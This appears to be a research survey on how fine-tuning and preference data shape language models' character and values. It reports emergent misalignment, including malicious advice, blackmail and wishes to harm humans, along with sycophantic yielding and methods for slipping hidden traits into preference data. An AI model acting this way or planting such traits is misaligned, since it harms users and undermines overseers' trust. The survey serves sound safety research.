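| A persona from SFT | The remaining responses fit a kind of assistant that would also have the trait |
| Gaps in the prompts | SFT doesn't cover the test situation, so the model falls back on pretraining |
| Misleading prompts | Some prompts encourage the trait whatever the response is |
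| Pretraining alone | The trait appears after any SFT |

To tell these apart, the team kept the prompts fixed and varied the teacher, the model that writes the responses. They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and made four datasets. One used the original responses, which came from two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For the other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each answered all the prompts. The team then trained the student, the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash, on each dataset.

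Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher, but not when the student learned from the original Olmo 3 responses or from Kimi or GLM. Among the three newer teachers, those that scored higher on a trait tended to produce students that also scored higher on it. Negative emotion, however, fell when the team switched from Gemini's own SFT data to the Olmo 3 prompts, and the choice of teacher made little difference.

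The team then tried to find out which responses mattered. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, either the Gemini response or the Olmo 3 response mentioned a date. The team trained on different combinations for these prompts and the rest:

| The 734 date prompts | The other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini responses | Olmo 3 responses | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo 3 responses | Absent |
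| Olmo 3 responses | Gemini responses | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini responses | Present |

The first row shows that Gemini's responses to about 7 percent of the prompts are enough to cause the trait, and the third shows that replacing them is enough to prevent it. Deleting the prompts, however, does not prevent it. In the last row, the student never saw the prompts that had seemed responsible and still became confused about the date. The team found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts, about 5 percent, on which Gemini or Olmo 3 had role-played.

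Replacement probably has a different effect from deletion because Olmo 3's responses show the student another way to handle prompts involving dates. If those examples are only deleted, the student has to generalise from the rest of Gemini's responses, which apparently fit an assistant that doubts the date. Similarly, deleting every one-sided answer about car bans from a dataset wouldn't teach a model to be balanced if it still learned to take sides from the answers about housing and schools.

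Redundancy is also part of the explanation. Either the date prompts or Gemini's other responses could cause date confusion alone. Nearly every small set of Gemini responses that the team added to Olmo 3 data raised the blackmail rate, including one with 89 examples, less than one percent of the total. The team points out that ordinary attribution simulates removing a little data, so it is poorly suited to cases where any large enough subset can cause the behaviour.

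These results weaken several of the seven explanations. Pretraining alone can't explain date confusion or blackmail, because both disappeared when other models wrote the responses. Neither gaps in the prompts nor misleading prompts can explain why changing only the responses had such a large effect. Subliminal learning is less likely because it is thought to require a teacher and student that started from the same parameters, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not. A single Gemini persona from pretraining doesn't fit well, since the same changes affected the three traits differently.

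Mild examples and a persona formed during SFT both remain plausible explanations. When the team mixed Gemini and Olmo 3 responses at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, as expected if many examples each contributed a little. Both explanations fit this result. For negative emotion, the Olmo 3 prompts may not have covered the relevant situations. Pretraining may also contribute, because even after training on Olmo 3 data, Gemini expressed more negative emotion than Olmo 3 did.

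The team calls the results preliminary. The experiments also used SFT, which trains the model to reproduce every word of a response. Preference pairs contain an explicit contrast, so their effects might be easier to trace.

### A behaviour that attribution did find

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, reports the clearest success with preference data. Goodfire is a company that studies how AI models work internally. OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, refused many harmful requests after SFT but complied after DPO if the request included a formatting instruction. For example, a user might ask for false information about a competitor "in no more than 50 words". Without the word limit, both versions refused.

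The researchers compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They gave the SFT model both versions' responses to 150 such requests and subtracted its average activations for the refusals from those for the harmful answers. The difference is a direction that represents the change in behaviour. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they also subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the chosen one. A pair scored high if the resulting direction was close to that of the behaviour change.

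In the five pairs with the highest scores, the chosen response complied with an explicit or insulting request and the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8 percent of the dataset, and repeated DPO. Harmful answers to 120 new requests fell by 63 percent. When they instead swapped the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs, harmful answers fell by 78 percent and maths performance dropped slightly. As in the Gemini experiments, training on the opposite example worked better than having no example.

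Twenty language models had written the responses in the dataset. The largest reduction, 84 percent, came from the cruder method of removing the data from the four models that seemed most responsible. This suggests that the harmful influence was spread over many pairs from a few models, so knowing which model wrote a response was more useful than scoring every pair.

Scoring the whole dataset with this method cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method related to influence functions and $500 for a language model that judged every pair. The $30 method reduced the behaviour more than either alternative when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives did better when they removed the smallest number of pairs tested.

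Refusal may be an unusually easy target. It was also the only behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter out, and the chosen and rejected responses in preference data often differ in whether they refuse. But removing 30,000 pairs still left more than a third of the harmful answers, so the behaviour was not traced to a handful of examples.

The five pairs with the lowest scores taught the opposite lesson, to refuse rather than comply. *Where do LLM values come from* points out that every behaviour has a most influential example, and that finding it doesn't explain why the opposing examples failed to prevent the behaviour. Explaining that requires knowing the net effect of the whole dataset.

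### Predicting the effect of a whole dataset

If a dataset's effect comes from thousands of small contributions, their average may be more informative than any single example. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, another Goodfire study, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used this average to predict what DPO would change. They tuned a Llama 3.1 8B model on Olmo 3's SFT data and used sparse autoencoders to find features in its activations. They grouped related features and measured how much more often each group appeared in the chosen responses of Olmo 3's preference data than in the rejected ones. Then they ran DPO and checked which features had become more or less common in the model's answers.

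The predictions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in how much the different groups changed. The team tested them on prompts from the same dataset, which probably made the task easier. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, accounting for 58 percent. Many of these kinds made up only about 0.1 percent of the data, too little to change the model noticeably.

Some of the predicted changes were unwelcome. In part of the dataset, the chosen responses complied with unsafe requests more than the rejected ones did, and the model became less safe after DPO. It also became more flattering towards users with speculative ideas about physics, and more likely to invent web links when asked about sensitive subjects.

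Preventing a predicted change was harder than predicting it. Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress four such behaviours, including the flattery about physics and the invented links, by filtering the data or changing the reward. All four became less common on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the links. When they filtered out examples of questionable fan fiction, DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. The SFT data contained many more similar stories, so the researchers suspect that related preference pairs strengthened a tendency the model already had.

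*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, makes similar predictions about values. This was also a MATS project, and *Where do LLM values come from* describes it at greater length. The researchers used a test with 43,960 questions, each of which forces a choice between two of 265 values, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health. A language model judged how far each answer favoured either value. The researchers then ranked all 265 values with the Bradley–Terry model, treating each comparison like a match between two players.

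Researchers ranked the values of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model after every training stage. The ranking changed most during the SFT that produces the Instruct model and during DPO, and least during the final reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers that a computer can check. SFT raised safety-related values, while DPO lowered them and raised others, such as luxury and sexual freedom. Bhatia and colleagues found little change in stances on most topics after ordinary preference tuning, so the result depends on how values are measured. For example, a model can become much more willing to discuss a risky subject without changing its position on immigration.

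To predict the shifts during DPO, the researchers calculated the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair, as Xiao and Aranguri had done. They also found a direction in the model's activations for each value, using example answers that strongly favour or oppose it. They then predicted each value's shift from how closely its direction matched the pairs' activation differences, on average. Across the 265 values, the predicted and actual shifts had a rank correlation of 0.741, where 1 would mean exactly the same order and 0 no relation.

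A random one percent of the examples gave similar predictions. For Olmo 3's preference data, that would be about 2,600 pairs. The signal therefore seems to be spread throughout the dataset, and that is when removing individual examples makes the least difference. Training on one percent wouldn't necessarily have the same effect as training on the full dataset. When the researchers ran DPO on only 16,000 of the pairs, the model's values changed less than with all of them.

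Training examples that have opposite effects partly cancel out. SFT on the safer half of WildChat made the Olmo model safer than SFT on the whole dataset did. Likewise, DPO on the less safe half of HH-RLHF's helpfulness data made the model less safe than DPO on all of that data did. A large, varied dataset can therefore affect a model's values less than a smaller part of it does.

However, the 265 values don't move independently, because for many of them the answer that favours the value most strongly is a refusal. A model can show respect for intellectual property, for instance, by declining to copy something. A model that refuses less will therefore score lower on dozens of values at once. Sun and colleagues conclude that most of the change during DPO came from Olmo 3 refusing less, and that their method was probably detecting this one shift.

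They wrote a new version of the test with questions and example answers that avoid refusals. Their method still had some success on it, but the values still moved together, though less closely. The longer account describes the overall results as "somewhat inconclusive". There is good evidence that DPO made Olmo 3 less cautious, since Bhalla and colleagues found the same effect when they used the data on a Llama model, but much weaker evidence that anyone can predict changes in 265 separate values.

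The same pairs can also have effects that their labels don't suggest. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that DPO would make the Olmo model safer. Instead, it became less safe. The researchers' explanation is that a less safe model wrote both responses in each pair, so even the chosen ones were much less safe than what the Olmo model would have written without the training.

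## Why do some small datasets change a model's character?

A few thousand training examples can make a model behave badly on subjects that the examples never mention. This effect is broader than that of Bhatia and colleagues' synthetic pairs, which changed a model's stances on the topics the pairs covered. Nearly all experiments on such broad changes use SFT, so they are only indirect evidence about preference tuning. The experiments that use preference pairs mostly concern milder traits, such as sycophancy.

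### From bad code to bad behaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with replies that contained insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Some answers expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. But *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that the effect depends on apparent intent. If the users in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, training on the same code doesn't make the model broadly misaligned.

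In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. The team trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, using three seeds, and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

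Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and no set of correct answers did. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. Only 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

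Newer replications show that the rate of misaligned answers varies widely. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 15 percent misaligned answers after SFT when the narrow task was summarisation and 47 percent when it was tutoring. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) compares different selections of 5 percent of the same bad data. One produced a rate of up to 60 percent, and another only 20 percent.

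Bad intent in a dataset may not be the only reason it changes a model's character. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on human answers to chemistry questions, using either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answer to each. The lowest-voted answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-voted ones caused some. Good chemistry answers don't suggest a bad character, so part of the effect may come from a model losing some of its earlier safety training.

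### Different datasets, similar directions

Training a model on bad medical advice changes it in much the same way as training it on bad financial advice, though the two have little in common. These misaligned models converged even though they moved far from their starting point, whereas the models tuned on Ivison and colleagues' small preference datasets did not move far.

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues found signs of this convergence inside the models. They used a misaligned model's average activations to extract a direction that could increase or reduce misalignment. They then compared the directions from models trained on different datasets using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Most similarities were above 0.8.

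Wang and colleagues found something similar with a sparse autoencoder. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

However, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, show that the convergence depends on the format of the training data. They extracted directions from two 32-billion-parameter models and averaged the similarities across layers:

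| Model | Training datasets compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
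| Qwen 2.5 | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The "unpopular tastes" are harmless statements of preference, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on them as conversation produced nearly the same direction as training on dangerous medical advice, but training on them as code did not. Li and colleagues found that removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned, while removing the model's own direction made it less misaligned. Two models can therefore give similarly bad answers for different internal reasons.

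### Which character would write this?

Marks and colleagues try to explain why narrow training has such broad effects with the persona selection model. They argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because predicting text requires predicting the people who wrote it or appear in it. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Each training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt.

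In its strictest form, this idea treats training examples as evidence and updates the odds between two characters, A and B:

new odds of A over B = old odds × P(response | prompt, A) / P(response | prompt, B)

Suppose a malicious programmer puts a security flaw in half of all answers and a helpful one does so in 1 percent. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 50. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000, two flawed answers raise them to 2.5 to 1. But if the user asks for a flaw and both characters would comply 90 percent of the time, the odds stay the same. Details such as headings also barely change the odds if both characters would use them equally often. Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly, and Marks and colleagues consider the strict form of this idea too strong, partly because later training creates a few internal features that the base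 model lacks.

The same reasoning applies to cases without malice. Training a model to use archaic names for birds can lead it to state that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues also consider a model that has to keep its instructions secret. It could claim not to know them or say that it can't share them. The first answer is a lie, so training on it should make the model more willing to lie elsewhere.

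Marks and colleagues apply the persona selection model to single responses. We can naturally extend it to preference pairs by asking which character would be more likely to give the chosen response than the rejected one. Any competent assistant might write the clear, well-organised responses that most popular datasets favour, and SFT has usually selected such an assistant already. The persona selection model therefore predicts that these datasets will have similar effects, whatever their topics and whoever rated them.

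A small dataset should have a broad effect if its choices consistently point to a different character. Pairs that favour a car ban might change only the model's view of the ban, since all sorts of people support one. If the chosen responses also sneer at motorists, the model should become ruder about other subjects too.

It would count against this account if pairs that clearly favour an unpleasant character changed the model's behaviour only on the topics they cover, or if pairs with no bearing on character changed the model's character anyway. The account is hard to refute, though, because someone can think of a character that fits almost any result after seeing it, so it is more convincing when it predicts a result in advance. The response-swapping experiments with Gemini fit the account, but they also fit other explanations.

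### Or does the model simply generalise?

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, in which a model behaves worst on prompts that resemble its training data. They collected 822 Chatbot Arena prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before training, they measured how far the model's activations for each prompt were from the average for the training prompts:

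distance = 1 − cosine similarity

A GPT model rated how evil the trained models' answers were. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The models showed almost no such pattern before training (−0.07). The team averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the relationship is probably weaker for individual prompts.

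Format mattered here too, since conversational data caused much less misalignment when the team rewrote it as code without changing the content. Across their format experiments, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 percent. The persona selection model doesn't obviously predict this, because dangerous medical advice seems to reflect the same bad character whether it's written as conversation or as code. Li and colleagues also found no link between distance and evilness in models prompted to act evil, which suggests that fine-tuning does something other than switch the whole persona.

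These results count against a complete switch to an evil character, but the persona selection model doesn't require one. A model might become only somewhat more malicious, and more so in familiar contexts. Distance is also better at predicting where a change will appear than what the change will be. It doesn't explain why training on bad car advice leads a model to suggest bank robbery instead of just giving more bad advice.

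The insecure-code control is consistent with both accounts, because explicitly requesting insecure code changes what the response implies about the Assistant and also makes the training prompts less like ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues have more direct evidence for personas. When they used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, some models' written reasoning referred to a "bad boy" or another character instead of ChatGPT. Both accounts may be right, with personas shaping the new behaviour and similarity to the training data determining where it appears.

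### A trait hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning is harder to explain by what a response shows about its writer. Cloud and colleagues introduced it in 2025, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model to love owls in its system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation, and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest, without the owl instruction. The student often names owls as its favourite animal.

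The effect is strongest when teacher and student come from the same base model, which Cloud and colleagues thought was a requirement. One proposed explanation is that the owl instruction shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student with the same starting parameters can imitate those numbers by learning a similar shift. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models.

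Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from LoRA, a method that trains a small adapter instead of the whole model. The adapter's rank limits how many independent changes it can make. In their experiments, transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters, but they had used the same learning rate for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest with the smallest adapters. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that had been told to love cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student with all its parameters trained. With 500,000 sequences, training all the parameters also transferred the preference strongly, so the effect doesn't depend on LoRA.

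A test can easily miss such a trait if it uses a different system prompt from the one used in training. Nief and colleagues trained one Qwen student with a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. When tested with that prompt, the student named the wolf as its favourite animal in 97.9 percent of answers. With Qwen's default prompt, it did so in 0.9 percent.

### Hidden traits in preference pairs

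Similar effects occur with DPO. The method from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, called logit-linear selection, looks for ordinary preference pairs that happen to agree with a hidden instruction s. It gives each pair the score

w = [log π(y_w|x,s) − log π(y_l|x,s)] − [log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)]

A pair scores high if the instruction makes the scoring model π favour the chosen response y_w over the rejected response y_l more than it otherwise would. The researcher keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains another model on them, without the instruction.

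In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used this method to select 25,000 of 740,000 existing pairs. One selection used an instruction to be extremely sycophantic, and another used an instruction to be evil. After DPO, all five models they tested showed more of the intended trait than before, and more than after training on a random subset. Four of the five were unrelated to the model that scored the pairs, so the effect didn't require a shared origin.

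These subsets are a strong counterexample to the idea that small preference datasets are interchangeable, because they came from the same collection and were the same size, yet changed the models in different ways. But Hu and colleagues had searched a dataset 30 times as large for pairs that agreed with one instruction, so the subsets were not typical samples.

A stronger KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent such changes. Feng and colleagues selected 15,000 pairs that agreed with a love of owls and trained models on them with different penalty strengths (β). The models barely acquired the preference at a β of 0.02, and raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened it. The researchers suggest that a stronger penalty makes models more likely to learn a simple change that fits many examples than to memorise each one separately. A hidden preference may be such a change. They chose the best learning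 rate for each β, so slower learning at a small β is unlikely to explain the result.

Preference labels can transmit a trait even when the responses come from a neutral model. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model write five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy, instructed to love cats, determined which sequences became the chosen and rejected responses. DPO on these pairs raised the first model's preference for cats by 5.5 points compared with a control, and swapping the labels lowered it by 7.9. The effects were small, and less consistent for other animals.

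A hidden trait can also get into a published model by accident. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo 3 models factual questions that they answered correctly, then objected with messages such as "That's wrong!" The SFT model switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time, and the model after DPO did so 32 percent of the time.

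None of the preference data showed a model giving in like this. Only 4 percent of the examples were conversations with several turns, and in the 11 where a user corrected a fact, the correction was reasonable. The behavior probably came from the pairs in which a large Qwen model wrote every chosen response and a small one wrote every rejected response. The larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO on only these pairs raised the rate to 35 percent, and DPO with the labels swapped reduced it to 0.6 percent.

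Blank and colleagues then tried 15 pairs of response-writing models. The log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the tuned models' sycophancy. SFT on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, which suggests that most of the trait came from the contrast between the two responses. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious response pairs with Goodfire's attribution method had little effect.

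The Olmo 3 dataset is much larger than the small datasets that tend to produce similar models, but the result shows that a dataset can have an effect that can't be seen in any single pair. Two developers could use the same prompts and equally sensible responses and still train very different models, because their responses came from different models.

### Traces inside the model

A model's activations can reveal changes that don't show up in conversation. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on 10,000 unrelated texts before and after narrow fine-tuning. They subtracted the earlier activations from the later ones at each of the first five tokens and averaged the differences. They translated the result into words and also added it to the model's activations while it generated text.

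One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Its activation differences translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the team added these differences while the model wrote a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a line about cat coffee.

The team tested 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment and some that had learned false facts. A GPT-5 agent that saw the activation results and could send each model five prompts identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning 91 percent of the time. An agent without the activation results did so 39 percent of the time, even with 50 prompts.

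Minder and colleagues think these traces are a form of overfitting. If every example concerns baking, a model can improve its predictions by always representing baking, even when it reads something else. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text made the traces too weak for the agent to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning reliably, though in some models it also weakened what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Broad chat tuning left little or no trace. It would therefore probably be hard to distinguish models tuned on general preference datasets with this method, and finding no trace wouldn't prove that the models are internally identical.

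Researchers can also look for hidden traits in a dataset before training on it. Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt that would make an unchanged model best fit the preference pairs. They first optimised the prompt as a list of numbers, then had the same model put it into words and kept the wording that fitted the pairs best. For the sycophantic subset, one recovered prompt included "I will only compliment you", followed by unrelated text about carbohydrates. Random subsets almost always produced generic prompts. The method found the hidden trait in at least one of three attempts for almost every model. However, a single prompt can describe only a dataset's most prominent effects, and Hu and colleagues tested the method only on data they had selected or generated to contain a trait.

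## How precisely can values be targeted?

Bhatia and colleagues showed that preference pairs can reverse a model's stance on a policy. A developer may want a more exact change, such as a model that supports a city's car ban about as often as its residents do and otherwise behaves as before. That requires controlling a value's strength and side effects as well as its direction.

### Asking for a particular mix of opinions

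Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how well the strength of a model's values can be controlled. They used OpinionQA, a collection of US survey questions with answers from different groups of people, and kept only the questions on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, 156 that divide college graduates from people with a high-school education or less, and 104 that divide evangelical Protestants from everyone else.

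Half of the questions in each set went into training, with 25 rewordings of each, so the datasets contain only 1,300 to 2,500 examples. Each dataset has eleven versions with the same prompts, but the share of examples that favour the first group's answer rises from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten.

They then trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, along five paths. Every path began with SFT, which taught the model to reply with an option's number. One path stopped there, and the others added DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a question and learns from the differences between their rewards. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used balanced data, so any imbalance came from the last stage.

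For DPO, each pair contains one answer from each group, and the mixture determines how often each group's answer is marked as chosen. The two answers differ almost only in opinion, so the model can't fit the labels by learning a style.

The agreement score measures which group the tuned model resembles:

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's most common answer, and n₂ is the same count for the second group. The amplification score compares the result with p, the first group's share of the training examples:

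amplification = agreement − p if p is above 0.5, and p − agreement if p is below 0.5

Suppose a developer wants a 70–30 split between the Democrats' and the Republicans' answers, and so uses a dataset in which 70 percent of the examples favour the Democrats' answer. On 100 test questions, the tuned model gives the Democrats' answer 81 times, the Republicans' answer 9 times and some other answer 10 times. Leaving out the other answers, its agreement score is 81/90, or 0.9, and its amplification is 0.9 − 0.7, or 0.2.

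The next table shows amplification in percentage points, averaged over the five paths and all unequal mixtures except 0 and 100 percent. The ranges cover the three models.

| Groups | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | +11.5 to +12.1 | −5.4 to +0.8 |
| College graduates and people with high school or less | +5.5 to +14.2 | −17.7 to −11.9 |
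| Evangelical Protestants and everyone else | +11.6 to +14.1 | −4.8 to −4.2 |

On the questions that the training covered, the models exaggerated the mixture. One possible reason is that the team counted only the option to which the model gave the highest probability. A model that leaned 70–30 towards the Democrats' answer on every question would then appear to agree with Democrats all the time. But the exaggeration remained when Liu and colleagues used the probabilities of all the options, so the counting method can't be the whole explanation.

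On the other questions, the models shifted in the same direction but usually by less than the mixture did. Their leaning followed the data between about 30 and 70 percent and then levelled off, so a developer who raised the Democrats' share from 70 to 90 percent would barely change the answers to new questions. The same dataset can instill a value too strongly on the questions it covers and too weakly on all others.

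The training path affected exaggeration more than the choice of model or groups did. Models whose training ended with GRPO exaggerated least. The team suggests that GRPO learns little once the model gives nearly the same answer every time, because the rewards hardly differ, whereas DPO keeps learning from its stored pairs. The models also came much closer to the requested mixture when they wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option. So the preference data alone doesn't determine how much a model exaggerates.

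### Removing a preference the model already has

In a second experiment, the team started from eleven Llama models that SFT had given different political leanings, from complete agreement with Republicans to almost complete agreement with Democrats. They then trained each model again on each of the eleven mixtures.

A second round of SFT could restore balance from any starting point, with a final mixture of 40 to 60 percent. Models trained with DPO kept much more of their earlier preference. A balanced dataset left them close to where they had started, and a model with an extreme leaning needed a clear majority of opposing examples to reach balance.

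This result is expected from DPO's objective. Balanced labels give both answers the same reward, so DPO trains the model to keep the reference model's odds between them. SFT on the same data trains the model to give each answer half of the time, regardless of what it did before. The learning rate was also 40 times as high for SFT as for DPO, which may have widened the contrast.

For some starting models, no mixture restored balance on the paths that included GRPO. A likely reason is that a model that always picks the Republicans' answer never produces the Democrats' answer, so GRPO can't reward it. The KL penalty can't be responsible, because the team had set it to zero for GRPO.

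A model's earlier training also affected how easily its final preference could be reversed. Among two-stage models that ended up agreeing with Democrats, a prompt to ignore earlier instructions and pick the Republicans' answer flipped 39 percent of answers if the first stage had been balanced, 14 percent if it had favoured Democrats, and 2 percent if it had favoured Republicans. But scaling back the final stage's parameter changes flipped 59 percent of answers in the models whose first stage had favoured Republicans, compared with 1 percent in those that had favoured Democrats throughout. Two models with identical agreement scores can therefore respond very differently to a hostile prompt or to further training.

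The preferences also spread to models the team had not targeted. The team had Llama models with these preferences answer 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, an exam in academic subjects or a set of school maths problems, and then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination the team tried, the smaller models leaned towards the same groups as their teachers, much as in the subliminal learning experiments.

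The models gave these opinions only by picking a number from a list. A user who asks about a car ban gets paragraphs of argument, in which a model can lean slightly, hedge or present both sides. Reducing each group to its most common answer also overstates the disagreement between them. If 51 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans support a policy, the two groups count as opposites although they barely differ, and the team notes that many of the questions have similar distributions of answers. Even an agreement score of exactly 0.5 doesn't mean that a model is neutral, because it could side firmly with Democrats on half of the questions and with Republicans on the rest. Within these limits, the main finding is fairly robust, since the exaggeration also appeared with two further seeds, with other data mixed in, and in models that were already instruction-tuned.

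### Matching a group changes other behaviour

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (August 2026), Zhao, Xiao and colleagues used the same surveys but looked for side effects. They adapted four instruction-tuned models to 13 demographic groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. They used three methods: a line in the prompt describing the group, SFT, and DPO. This gave 156 conditions in total.

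The team rewrote the survey questions as messages from a user and had a language model write replies that argue for each answer. The chosen reply in each pair argued for the group's most common answer, and the rejected reply argued for a different one. Each group had between 13,500 and 28,170 pairs. The team then tested the models on 265 questions left out of training.

The next table shows how often a model preferred a group's answer on the test questions where the groups' most common answers differ.

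| Method | Model adapted to that group | Model adapted to another group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Description in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| SFT | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

DPO moved the models towards the intended group's answers, not just towards popular ones. But even after training on many thousands of consistent pairs, the models missed their own group's answer more than half the time on new questions where the groups disagreed. The same amount of data also helped some groups more than others. The models already matched Democrats better than Republicans before DPO, and DPO about doubled the gap. The models' match with women's answers improved about three times as much as their match with men's, and ended up higher.

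To look for side effects, the team measured seven kinds of sycophancy. Some tests checked whether a model gave up a correct answer when the user doubted it. Others used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, limited to cases where the forum had decided they had. Raters scored how warmly the model affirmed the writer, how far it accepted the writer's version of events, and how much it avoided a plain verdict. None of the prompts contained a usable clue about the user's group.

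Adapting to Democrats made three of the four starting models affirm the writers more, and adapting to Republicans made all four affirm them less. The Democrat-adapted models also gave up fewer correct answers when challenged. More affirmation and less yielding push sycophancy in opposite directions, so a single sycophancy score could miss both changes. Nine of the 52 models trained with DPO looked almost unchanged on the average of the seven measures, even though at least one measure had shifted by more than a standard deviation in each model.

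Some of these changes may reflect opinions rather than sycophancy. A model that has learned one group's views on family duties will judge a quarrel between relatives differently. Zhao and colleagues found that the posts with the largest differences often touched on a survey question that the two parties answered in opposite ways. The differences between groups are also somewhat uncertain because the team trained each model only once.

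The training method also had side effects. SFT made the verdicts blunter in all 52 cases, by more than one point on a five-point scale, whichever group it was supposed to represent. DPO stayed much closer to the original model on the three measures from the Reddit test, and it matched the target group better than SFT in 83 percent of the comparisons. DPO's tie to the reference model made old preferences hard to remove in the previous experiment, but it probably helped here.

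### One value at a time

Matching a demographic group's answers may be an unusually indirect way to target any one value, because those answers combine many values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on single values instead. They started with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 49 of these, they collected 4,000 pairs per value from six public preference datasets, choosing pairs in which one response clearly served the value better. For each value, they then used DPO to train a separate copy of each of four Olmo and Qwen models.

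Each test describes a situation in which two values lead to different actions. The score is the fraction of the possible improvement that training achieved. If a model acted on honesty in 60 percent of cases before training and 80 percent afterwards, it gained 20 of a possible 40 percentage points and scores 0.5. If the rate fell instead, the score is the drop divided by the original rate, as a negative number.

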